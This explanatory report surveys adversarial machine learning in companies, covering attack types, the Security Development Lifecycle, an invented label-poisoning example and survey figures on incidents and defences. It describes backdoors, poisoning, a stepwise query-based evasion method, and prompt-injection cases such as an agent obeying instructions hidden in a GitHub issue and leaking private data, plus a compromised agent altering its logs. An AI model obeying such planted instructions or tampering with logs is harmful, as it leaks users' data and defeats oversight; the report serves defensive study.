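# Adversarial machine learning in corporate development: obstacles, responsibilities and organisational practice

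## What is adversarial machine learning, and where does it enter a company's development process?

A machine-learning (ML) model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To catch fraudulent payments, for example, a bank labels past payments as fraudulent or legitimate, then runs a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of deliberate attacks on these models and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of these systems and their dependence on data.

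In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) write a model as a function f with parameters ω. Training chooses ω so that f(X, ω) = Y for the training inputs X and their labels Y, and the company hopes that f(Xₜ, ω) ≈ Yₜ for new inputs Xₜ and their labels Yₜ. An attacker can alter X or Y before training, alter Xₜ after training, or change nothing and extract information from the model's outputs.

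The two broad kinds of model are predictive models, which sort inputs into classes or estimate a number, and generative models, which produce text or images. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most industrial applications were still predictive, though generative ones had recently spread.

### From raw data to a running model

The work starts with data engineers, who build the pipelines that collect records, transform them and deliver them in usable form. Data scientists explore those records, choose a type of model, train it and evaluate it, usually on a test set of labelled data kept out of training. ML engineers then deploy the model and keep it working at scale. *AI Application Operations* (2026) defines the roles roughly this way and adds a product manager, called a product owner where the job is closer to the customer. This person sets the business requirements and decides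 which features come first.

DevOps engineers look after software in operation, and *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) assigns them the packaging, release and continuous monitoring of models. In many companies they belong to a platform team that runs the shared servers and tools. The security team protects the company's infrastructure as a whole. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Depending on the organisation's size, the two roles were in separate teams, in the same team, or held by one person.

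Job titles are only a rough guide to who does this work. *Who Needs MLOps* (2021) assigns deployment to application developers, whereas *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) treats ML engineering as a distinct occupation and notes that many people who handle data have neither "data" nor "ML" in their title. When Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, 18% preferred to describe their role in their own words.

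Most companies retrain their models on newer data as customers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods. MLOps is the set of practices and tools that companies use to repeatedly train, test, release and monitor their models. The name follows DevOps, the practice of combining software development and operations so that teams can release small changes often. *Who Needs MLOps* describes one established version, proposed by the consultancy ThoughtWorks, in which a team with mixed skills releases code, data and models together in small increments that it can reproduce later.

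MLOps differs from ordinary software development because a model can change when its data changes, even if nobody edits the code. This matters for security because some of that data may come from the product's users, including those who want to abuse it.

### Where each attack enters

Poisoning takes place before or during training. The attacker inserts or changes training records so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The simplest method, label flipping, gives an unchanged record the wrong label. Some attackers want to ruin the model altogether. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which researchers filled messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Other attackers want the model to give wrong answers only on a few chosen cases. An attacker does not always need to control the labels,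 because anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, and the service will label it.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model performs normally until it receives an input containing a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker adds this pattern to some of the training inputs and gives them a label of the attacker's choice, so the model learns to associate the two. In BadNets (2017), the first published attack of this type, the pattern was a small patch in the image. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings to trigger errors in face recognition. The attacker generally needs to alter both the training data and the input to the running model.

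In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which small change to each pixel or value moves the output furthest towards the wrong class. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate these changes from the model's replies, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, create an adversarial example for it and try that example on the target model, which often works.

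Evasion attacks in the field are usually less sophisticated than the mathematics suggests. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used optimisation.

Two more attacks require only the ability to query a deployed model. In model stealing, the attacker sends the model many inputs and trains a copy on those inputs and the outputs they produce. In membership inference, the attacker submits a particular record and judges from the output whether it was in the training data, because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If the training data came only from patients with one disease, membership reveals a patient's diagnosis.

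Prompt injection is peculiar to language models, which receive their operator's instructions and outside material as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore type competing instructions into a chat, or hide them in a web page, e-mail or document that the model later reads for someone else. The harm depends largely on what the company has connected to the model. Vassilev and colleagues point to models that search corporate databases, browse the web or run commands on a computer.

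### Accidents and ordinary break-ins

Models also fail without any attacker. The most common cause is data drift, in which the inputs a deployed model receives gradually stop resembling its training data. For example, a fraud detector trained before a new payment method existed will misjudge payments made with it. Siva Kumar and colleagues excluded such shifts and accidental corruption of inputs from their study, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that only make a model inaccurate. Grosse and colleagues use "safety" for benign failures and "security" for those an attacker causes, but the practitioners they surveyed conflated the two.

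Drift is easily confused with an attack because a drop in accuracy looks much the same whatever its cause. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can also expose a model to attack. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on signals from the running plant because the signals drift. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors while operators collect this data can teach the detector to accept the readings that a later attack will produce.

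Attacks on the surrounding software fall outside AML. Somebody who copies a model file from an unprotected server, or floods a prediction service with traffic until it stops responding, needs no knowledge of machine learning. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, exclude denial-of-service attacks from AML for this reason, and because conventional security measures can deal with them. The distinction is useful for definitions, but a single attack can involve both kinds. Using a stolen password to enter a data store is an ordinary break-in, and it may also be the first step in poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues include access controls on training data, a conventional measure, among the protections they recommend against poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases.

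### The Security Development Lifecycle

Companies had a method for building security into ordinary software before they began to worry about the security of machine learning models. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which attaches a fixed set of security tasks to each stage of development, grew out of Microsoft's response to two worms in 2001. In July, CodeRed spread through the company's web server software by exploiting an error in a single line of code, in a component that ran by default. Nimda hit the same year. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts that in January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo that put security at the centre of the company's work.

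Microsoft then paused development in one product group after another, according to the account that Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance at the time, gave to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The team behind a component of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, had already stopped for security work in late 2001. In the last week of January 2002, about four instructors trained the 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, and on February 1 those people put aside their other work to look for vulnerabilities. They had finished the review by the end of March. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products took their turns between March and the summer, each for one to two months. Directions on Microsoft (2002) also reported that the February freeze was within the Windows Division. The pause is often described less precisely, as a halt of the whole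 company. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, write, for example, that it stopped developing any new software for two months in January 2002. According to Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, Gates told customers that the security effort had cost more than $100 million in six months, and most of that came from the pause in writing code.

During these halts, teams did in weeks the tasks that belonged throughout development, and Microsoft then spread those tasks across the whole process. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the result. When a team plans a product, a central security group assigns it an adviser. During design, the team writes threat models, which state who might attack, with what access and to what end. Programmers then follow coding standards, run tools that scan the code for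 known kinds of error, and feed the program malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. A second round of review follows when the product is functionally complete. Before release, people from outside the product team carry out a Final Security Review, and after release the company investigates reported vulnerabilities and their causes. Microsoft's security staff ranked threat modelling as the most valuable of these tasks. They did not regard penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product, as a way to achieve security, and if it found many bugs at a late stage, they concluded that the earlier work had gone wrong.

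Most of the evidence that the SDL works comes from Microsoft. Lipner and Howard said it was too early for firm claims, but they reported only one security bulletin in two years for the new version of the web server that CodeRed had attacked. Siva Kumar and colleagues later cited a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and a 91% fall from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. These figures compare successive products, so they cannot separate the effect of the SDL from that of other changes between versions. A total of 122 organisations, including Google and IBM, were using some form of the SDL by 2020.

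Microsoft had added material on AI and machine learning to the SDL by 2022, and Microsoft (2026) describes a further expansion to cover security concerns specific to AI. The SDL fits machine learning awkwardly in one respect, because the code that trains a poisoned model may be flawless. CodeRed exploited a faulty line of code that a reviewer could find and a patch could correct. In a poisoned model, the fault starts in the training records and training spreads it across the parameters, so repair may mean finding the bad records and training again.

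### An invented example: the mislabelled fraud data

Suppose a payments company retrains its fraud detector every quarter on one million past payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. A contractor's staff label the payments. One annotator, who handles the gift-card merchants, works for a fraud ring and labels all 300 fraudulent gift-card purchases from new accounts as legitimate. The data team passes the file to the modelling team, which trains on 80% of it, tests on the other 20%, and releases a detector that approves such purchases. The ring then starts buying gift cards in bulk.

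| Team | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | A complete file in the right format, with fraud at 0.97% of records instead of 1.00% | Which labels are false |
| Data scientists | A detector that catches 90% of labelled fraud, as it did last quarter | The false labels in their own test set |
| ML engineers and platform team | Normal response times and a rise in gift-card purchases | Whether those purchases are fraudulent, until customers dispute them weeks later |
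| Security team | No intrusion; the annotator used a valid account for its proper purpose | The meaning of the labels |
| Product owner | Fewer blocked customers, and later a growing bill for refunds | The link between the refunds and one annotator's work |

The company relies most on the data scientists' test. The test set holds 2,000 real frauds, 60 of which the annotator falsely labelled as legitimate. The detector misses those 60 and catches 1,746 of the other 1,940. Its measured detection rate is therefore 90%, because the test counts only the 1,940 frauds labelled as fraud, but its true rate is 87.3%. The test does not reveal this error because the same annotator labelled both the training data and the test set.

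Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a whole model, which usually shows up in its standard performance measures, from poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases, which is notoriously hard to defend against. They also describe experiments in which researchers flipped labels to corrupt a model's answers for one subgroup. The number of false records needed depended on the size of the subgroup. In the example, 300 records, or 0.03% of the file, are enough.

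When the refunds mount up, the company will probably first suspect drift, meaning that fraudsters have found a new trick and the detector needs fresh data. If the same annotator labels that data, the next version will have the same blind spot. An honest annotator who had misread the instructions could have produced the same file, and nothing in the model would show whether the mislabelling was deliberate. To find out, someone would have to match the fraud investigators' records of disputed payments against the data team's log of who labelled each record, if the team kept one. That requires cooperation between groups that often had little to do with one another in the companies Mink and colleagues studied.

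## How often are companies' models attacked, and how many companies defend them?

Companies rarely publish reports of attacks on their models. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents into a database of 32 cases. The published accounts left out basic facts about the company and the application, so nobody could properly investigate the attackers' motives. Estimates of how common attacks and defences are therefore have to come from people inside companies, and their answers vary a great deal depending on who is asked and what counts as an attack.

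### The 2020 interviews

Siva Kumar and colleagues made the first such attempt, publishing their interviews at 28 organisations in 2020. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and most were in the United States or Europe. The researchers included no start-ups and chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning. By their count, 22 worked in fields where security is a constant concern, such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking. One would expect defences to be more common in this group than among companies at large.

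Three organisations said that they secured their ML systems, and 22 said that they did not. The remaining three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. In their introduction, Siva Kumar and colleagues report that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools and wanted guidance, but in their findings they give the figure as 22 of 25. The higher count may include the three government bodies, though the researchers do not say so. The percentages are nearly the same (89% and 88%), but only 22 of all 28 organisations (79%) said that they had no defence.

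All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business. Only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it, and only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML). One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and considered AML "futuristic".

Each organisation also picked the one attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four backdoors, four model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), three membership inference and two adversarial examples. These add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one count is wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and one financial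 company in the interviews mentioned Tay by name. Tay was posting harmful messages within 24 hours of its release (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*). No organisation picked an attack through the supply chain, meaning the outside software, data and models that a company builds on.

The ranking records fears. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave no count of attacks that the organisations had suffered.

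### Twenty-four circumventions, five attacks on models

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had already experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers then asked them to describe the most severe case.

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
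| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other conventional attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. In the third, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the two people who reported poisoning said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described a case similar to the gift-card example. Staff at a partner company, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. Excluding the two doubtful cases, three of 139 people (about 2%) described a deliberate attack on a model.

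The 17.3% figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the nine unclear replies may include further attacks, and because up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who probably had no product for anyone to attack. It could be too high because the sample favours people who would recognise an attack. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software package for attacking and defending models. Nearly 29% of participants said they knew about AML, and a few people declined to take part because they knew too little or saw no relevance to their work. The figure is also a share of people rather than of companies, and it is not a yearly rate because the question had no time limit.

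Accidents that look like attacks also make attacks harder to count. One participant described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter made a single family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

About 17% of participants rated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months as high or very high, and half rated it as low or very low. Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues had asked participants for their most pressing security challenges. The answers included 21 mentions of AML, 35 of conventional security and 52 of data problems such as leaks. Poisoning again ranked as the most relevant attack, but it was also first on the questionnaire, and the researchers suspected that people had tired by the time they reached the others.

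For defences, participants ticked the measures their organisation used from a list of seven: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. Grosse and colleagues then estimated which factors went with a longer list, using ordinal regression, a method that separates the influence of each factor from that of the others. Three factors mattered:

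- how long the organisation had had models in production, which they call AI maturity (p = 0.004)
- whether the participant had met a circumvention (p = 0.012)
- how high the participant rated the risk of an attack (p = 0.013)

The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if no link existed. It was 0.87 for company size, so large companies did not report noticeably more measures than small ones.

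Companies may add defences after an attack, but those that already test their models and investigate incidents will also notice more attacks. The survey's measure of defence is loose. Written guidelines count as much as a security test, so an organisation could report three or four measures without doing anything that would stop a poisoned record. The survey therefore does not contradict bleaker results from interviews, such as Mink and colleagues' finding that all but one of their 21 interviewees had no defence against AML.

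None of the factors that Grosse and colleagues tested predicted which participants encountered a circumvention, but they had only 24 cases and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants who dismissed an attack often said that the attacker would lack the access it required. Fourteen said that outsiders had no access to their training data, 11 that nobody could reach the inputs an evasion attack would have to change, and seven that their model was not open to the queries needed to steal it.

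### What an outsider can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, examined how often that reason holds. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 practitioners, just over half of whom had models in production. They did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with a product such as ChatGPT. Participants with several projects chose one and stated which parts of it third parties could access. Third parties meant the general public, not the company's employees or clients.

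| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The rows fall short of 100% at least partly because 70 people left some questions unanswered.

Each attack needs a different combination of types of access. A backdoor needs access to both training data and inputs, which was available in 4.7% of cases. Evasion with full knowledge of the model was possible in 4.1% of cases, evasion by queries alone in 34.6%, model stealing in 35.3% and membership inference in 37.3%. A quarter of the participants gave outsiders no access.

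Grosse and colleagues then compared these conditions with the ones academics assume. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. The researchers used the share of data from public sources as a rough guide to what an outsider could alter, and for fewer than 11% of participants that share was between 10% and 30%. In 25 of 40 papers on model stealing, the attack needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12% of participants set a query limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit.

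The researchers concluded that all the attacks they studied are possible in practice, but that academic threat models overestimate what attackers can do. They suggested that outsiders' limited access may explain why earlier studies found few incidents and only low to medium concern among practitioners.

The figures support them on poisoning and on attacks that need the model's parameters, but less so on attacks by query, to which more than a third of the models were open. The mismatch with the academic papers also makes companies look safer than they are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries works just as well on a model that allows a million. Grosse and colleagues make this point and calculate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could threaten between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models. The lower figure counts only models that allowed at least 100 queries, while the higher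 one includes those with a lower limit.

An attacker may not need direct access to the training data. Among participants who kept their training data closed, fewer than half used no public data, and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An outsider can plant bad records in those sources for the company to collect. Almost half of all participants also took somebody else's model and trained it further on their own data, so a backdoor could already be in the model when they got it. The table also leaves out insiders, because employees and clients did not count as third parties.

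Companies do not seem to restrict access for security reasons. Grosse and colleagues found no link between access and participants' knowledge of security or AI security, and they suggest that the business model or the application may determine access. If so, access may widen as soon as a company turns an internal model into a product. The researchers also warn that participants can report only the access routes they know about, so the real exposure may be higher.

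### Do academic threat models describe real attackers?

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and companies, still describes relatively few documented incidents alongside a large academic literature. According to the paper, attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise, which are cheaper and more reliable than an attack calculated against a particular model. Nobody has yet used such calculated attacks on a large scale. The 32 cases that Grosse and colleagues collected in 2024 are consistent with this, since many of them came from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. So is the case of attackers who evaded a phishing detector by cropping and blurring images.

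Critics use this evidence to argue that the academic work solves the wrong problem. Its defenders can reply that a threat model should cover the strongest plausible attacker, because a rare attack may do great harm and attackers may turn to harder methods once companies block the easy ones. Similarly, Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to prepare for attacks that are still uncommon. Grosse and colleagues also hold that a company whose system meets the academic assumptions has to defend it, however few such companies there are.

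People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A paper that assumes unlimited queries is of little use for a fraud detector that only the bank can query, but it may accurately describe the situation of a public image classifier without a query limit. When companies assess risk, they have to start from their own system's access arrangements rather than an average across companies.

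### Products that read untrusted text

Language-model products weaken the argument that companies' models have little exposure to attackers, because prompt injection does not require permission to query the model. A company whose assistant summarises incoming e-mail could truthfully have told Grosse and colleagues in 2023 that no third party may query it, even though anyone who knew an employee's e-mail address could send text that the model would process.

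Agents are the most exposed. They are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal through many steps and use other software to do so. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that any outside data an agent consults can carry injected instructions. They cite several flaws of this general kind that are listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw that required no click from the victim.

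Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), a summary of a report by Cisco, which sells network and security products, describes another case. Someone hid instructions in an issue, the equivalent of a bug report, that they filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent read the issue, followed the instructions and leaked data from private repositories. Cisco also tested eight models with public parameters and found that attacks spread over several turns of a conversation succeeded in up to 92% of attempts.

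Catalogue entries and laboratory tests show that an attack works, but not how often criminals have used it. Pustozerova and colleagues plot incidents from a monitor run by the OECD and report that the number is growing and that a large fraction involve language models and agents. Only some of these incidents are attacks on AI systems, because the monitor also covers harm that AI systems cause without an attacker. The total would also probably rise as more products came into use, even if each product stayed equally safe.

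The low exposure that Grosse and colleagues measured in 2023 may therefore still hold for many predictive models inside companies, but it is a poor guide to the exposure of a product that reads e-mail, web pages or bug reports from strangers.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys, most of them by companies that sell security products, give higher figures. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, publish a yearly study of data breaches (IBM, 2025; IBM, 2026). It covered 600 organisations in 2025, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*, and 602 in 2026. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells protection for AI models, surveyed IT and security leaders. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a survey of a larger group of professionals by Check Point, another security vendor.

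| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations in a study of data breaches | A breach of an AI model or application | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach targeting an AI model or application | More than 20% |
| HiddenLayer, March 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | An AI security breach in the past 12 months | 31% did not know whether they had had one |
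| Check Point, in IT Brew, May 2026 | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals | An "AI-related security incident" | 54%, and another 24% could not tell |

Check Point's 54% figure is almost no evidence about AML. Check Point divided the incidents into three categories: employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, phishing or deepfakes made with AI, and confidential data leaked to or through AI services. None of these requires an attack on a model that the company built.

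IBM's question is closer to the subject, but *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that every organisation in the 2026 sample had already suffered a data breach, so the figure is not a rate for companies in general. It corresponds to about 78 organisations in 2025 and more than 120 in 2026, and part of the rise may be because more companies now have an AI application to attack. IBM's other headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", concerns attackers who use AI as a tool, mostly for impersonation and malware.

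Attackers often breach AI applications by ordinary means. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that these breaches rarely start with the model. In about one in five affected companies, the attackers got in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. The 2026 study includes one attack from the AML literature, model inversion. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of such a breach at $6 million, but an average does not show how many occurred.

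The supply chain was the most common cause of AI security incidents in IBM's 2025 study, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. HiddenLayer's respondents most often blamed malware hidden in public repositories of models and code, which 35% cited as a source of breaches. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in that answer, but the supply chain is prominent in both surveys, and none of the 28 organisations chose it as their worst fear in 2020.

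Two other surveys use even broader definitions. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, found that nearly one in three organisations had suffered a major "AI-related" security incident within a year, according to Business Today's *AI Governance Gap*. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) gives the highest figure, four in five, but this combines incidents with vulnerabilities, which are exploitable weaknesses that a company can have without ever being attacked.

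None of these percentages is comparable to the 2% who described a deliberate attack in 2022. Grosse and colleagues could identify an attack on a model in only five of 24 positive answers, even though they had asked people who work with models every day. Security managers answering a broader question are unlikely to have distinguished attacks on models from other incidents more carefully.

Independent research has not established how common attacks or defences are. Kakkad and colleagues' survey, published in February 2026, had only 12 participants, all professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background worried more about AML, which is plausible, but 12 responses are too few to estimate how common either attacks or defences are.

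Incident records have a different weakness, which is that they may miss attacks on companies' own models. For its 2026 report, the telecommunications company Verizon studied more than 31,000 security incidents from between November 2024 and November 2025. IT Brew's account of the report's AI trends covers employees' use of unapproved tools and attackers' use of AI to help with phishing and other familiar techniques, but not attacks on companies' own models. Such attacks may be rare, or the investigators of ordinary break-ins may have no reason to look for them.

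### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

A successful attack on a model may leave little evidence. Someone copying a model can send queries that look like a busy customer's, and a poisoned model can pass its owner's test, as in the gift-card example. Siva Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on ML systems. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, as if people had guessed, and the researchers discarded them.

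In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of respondents could not say whether they had suffered an incident, and 24% in Check Point's could not, which suggests that the difficulty persists. A low count of incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly for companies that do not monitor their models, although this uncertainty does not prove that there are many hidden attacks.

Companies also keep quiet about attacks they notice. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of the reaction, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. Existing schemes for recording incidents also have gaps. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not cover features specific to agents. Investigating an incident with a simple classifier may require only one input and one output,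 but the cause of an agent's incident may lie many steps earlier, in a document it read or a note it wrote to its own memory.

To reconstruct such an attack, the company would need a record of the agent's messages, its tool use, and everything it read from or wrote to memory. European law requires companies to keep logs for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises an agent gradually may take longer than that. An agent under an attacker's control might also alter the logs.

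### How many companies have defences now

More companies report some form of protection than in 2020, but it is mostly general security. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser conducted with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with the general tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud providers' products, controls developed in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security.

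This order makes sense if most attackers come in through stolen passwords, exposed interfaces and infected packages, because conventional measures then deal with most of the present danger. Many companies have not taken even those measures. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that in IBM's 2026 study only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models, and 92% of those with an AI-related breach lacked adequate ones. The gap between the two groups suggests that access controls help, but it could also arise because companies look harder for missing controls after a breach.

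Other surveys measure confidence rather than defences. In Cisco's report, 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they were deploying. The consulting firm PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders which cyber threats they felt least ready for, and attacks on AI systems came first (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). Cisco and PwC both sell help with securing AI systems. Their figures also depend on what respondents mean by readiness, which may be a firewall at one company and a tested model at another.

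For these reasons, nobody knows whether the share of organisations that secure their models has risen from three in 25 in 2020 to ten or fifteen in 25. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked about protection against attacks on models, whereas most later surveys ask about protection for AI in general. A company can have one kind of protection without the other. Strict access controls, for instance, would not have stopped the annotator in the gift-card example.

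## Why do the people who build models know so little about attacks on them?

Hardly anything in an ML practitioner's job or education calls for knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML). In a study published in August 2023, Mink and colleagues drew this conclusion from interviews with 21 data scientists and data engineers. They recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing website, and required at least a year's experience of building predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company. The participants had one to 14 years of experience, and their projects included work on house prices, recorded conference calls and military data.

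The recruitment advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in either. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average and began with questions about how participants learned and how their teams worked. The interviewers left adversarial machine learning (AML) until last, asked what each participant understood by it, and only then defined it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about AML. Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two models against each other to produce realistic synthetic data.

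Mink and colleagues studied freelancers aged 23 to 37, who may not be typical of people who build models. They set out to find obstacles, not to measure how common each one is.

### What jobs and courses require

Machine learning produces more new material than anyone can follow, so the participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree demanded. Only one of them, a defence contractor, could recall a task that explicitly involved AML. The contractor's clients rarely asked for it, and the team had to persuade data suppliers that such attacks happen. Clients or managers often set the requirements for the other participants, who doubted that these people knew or cared about AML.

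Company security training dealt with passwords, phishing and access to code and data. A few participants had taken a more specialised course, often because a client or government agency required it, but none of these courses covered attacks on models. Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial AML certificate that a client could have required. Three participants had come across AML at university, all during a master's degree. None had come across it in an online course, although many, particularly those without a technical degree, had learned machine learning that way.

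Those who looked for information mostly found research papers. The defence contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them. Another participant had to read a paper three or four times because it didn't explain the basics, and others complained that papers present new techniques without showing what they would mean for a working system. Blogs, podcasts and social media reached more people, usually by chance, but focused on attacks and offered few remedies. Practitioners often started from a blog post and dug deeper when learning about other topics, but no participant had done so with AML.

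Participants could have learned about attacks from colleagues, whom they relied on to explain papers and recommend courses, but only the defence contractor worked with specialists in the security of machine learning. One data engineer's company held lunches where staff could present work that might interest other teams, but nobody had ever given a talk on security.

Several participants also believed that security and machine learning were separate fields, which gave them little reason to look into AML. After the interviewers explained the connection, some of them wanted to learn more, while others still considered it outside their expertise.

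### Testing for accuracy

Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model for vulnerability to adversarial attacks before release. The others measured accuracy or similar metrics, which describe how a model performs on data like its test set. An attacker chooses inputs that differ from the test set in ways that make the model fail, so a high score gives no assurance against attacks.

Some teams also tried to break their models by hand. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could find an input that the model got wrong. This could expose a weakness, but people who test by hand tend to try negative numbers, very large numbers or unusual formats. They are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that an evasion attack uses.

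None of the participants monitored their running models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, some waited for clients to complain, and several did not monitor their models at all. One engineer's team occasionally compared current data with data from a month earlier. This comparison might reveal a crude poisoning attack, but it would probably miss the few false labels in the gift-card example.

### The engineer who looked to the backend

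The engineer whose team compared the data worked for a contractor that offered its models through an exposed programming interface (API), which lets outside software submit inputs and receive predictions. Asked about AML, the engineer named adversarial examples as a concern but thought they "can only happen on the backend of our company", meaning its internal servers and databases. The engineer saw little reason to worry, since an attacker would have to get far enough inside to modify the company's data, which would be difficult and would cause bigger problems anyway.

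This reasoning fits an intruder who tampers with stored data. Evasion is different, because the attacker changes their own input before sending it:

1. The attacker submits an input through the API and notes the prediction.
2. They change one or more values slightly and submit it again.
3. If the API returns a confidence score, the score shows whether the change brought the model closer to the wrong answer. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the one they want to use, checking that the label stays wrong.
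4. They repeat this until they have an input that serves their purpose and that the model misjudges.

The attacker never enters the backend, and the company's logs would show a client making requests, which is what the API is for.

Mink and colleagues describe the system as unknowingly vulnerable. They did not attack it, and the engineer did not disclose what the models were for, so the size of the risk is unclear. It would depend on how carefully the company vetted its clients, how many queries it allowed, and what anyone could gain from a wrong prediction. For example, a client would gain nothing by fooling a model that served only that client. The engineer had ruled out the attack in the mistaken belief that it required a break-in, and so had not considered any of these factors.

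A data scientist who was also a manager in banking made a similar mistake. Clients could submit inputs to the bank's models and receive predictions, yet the manager expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. Conventional security keeps out unauthorised users, but it does not stop an authorised client from using ordinary queries for membership inference.

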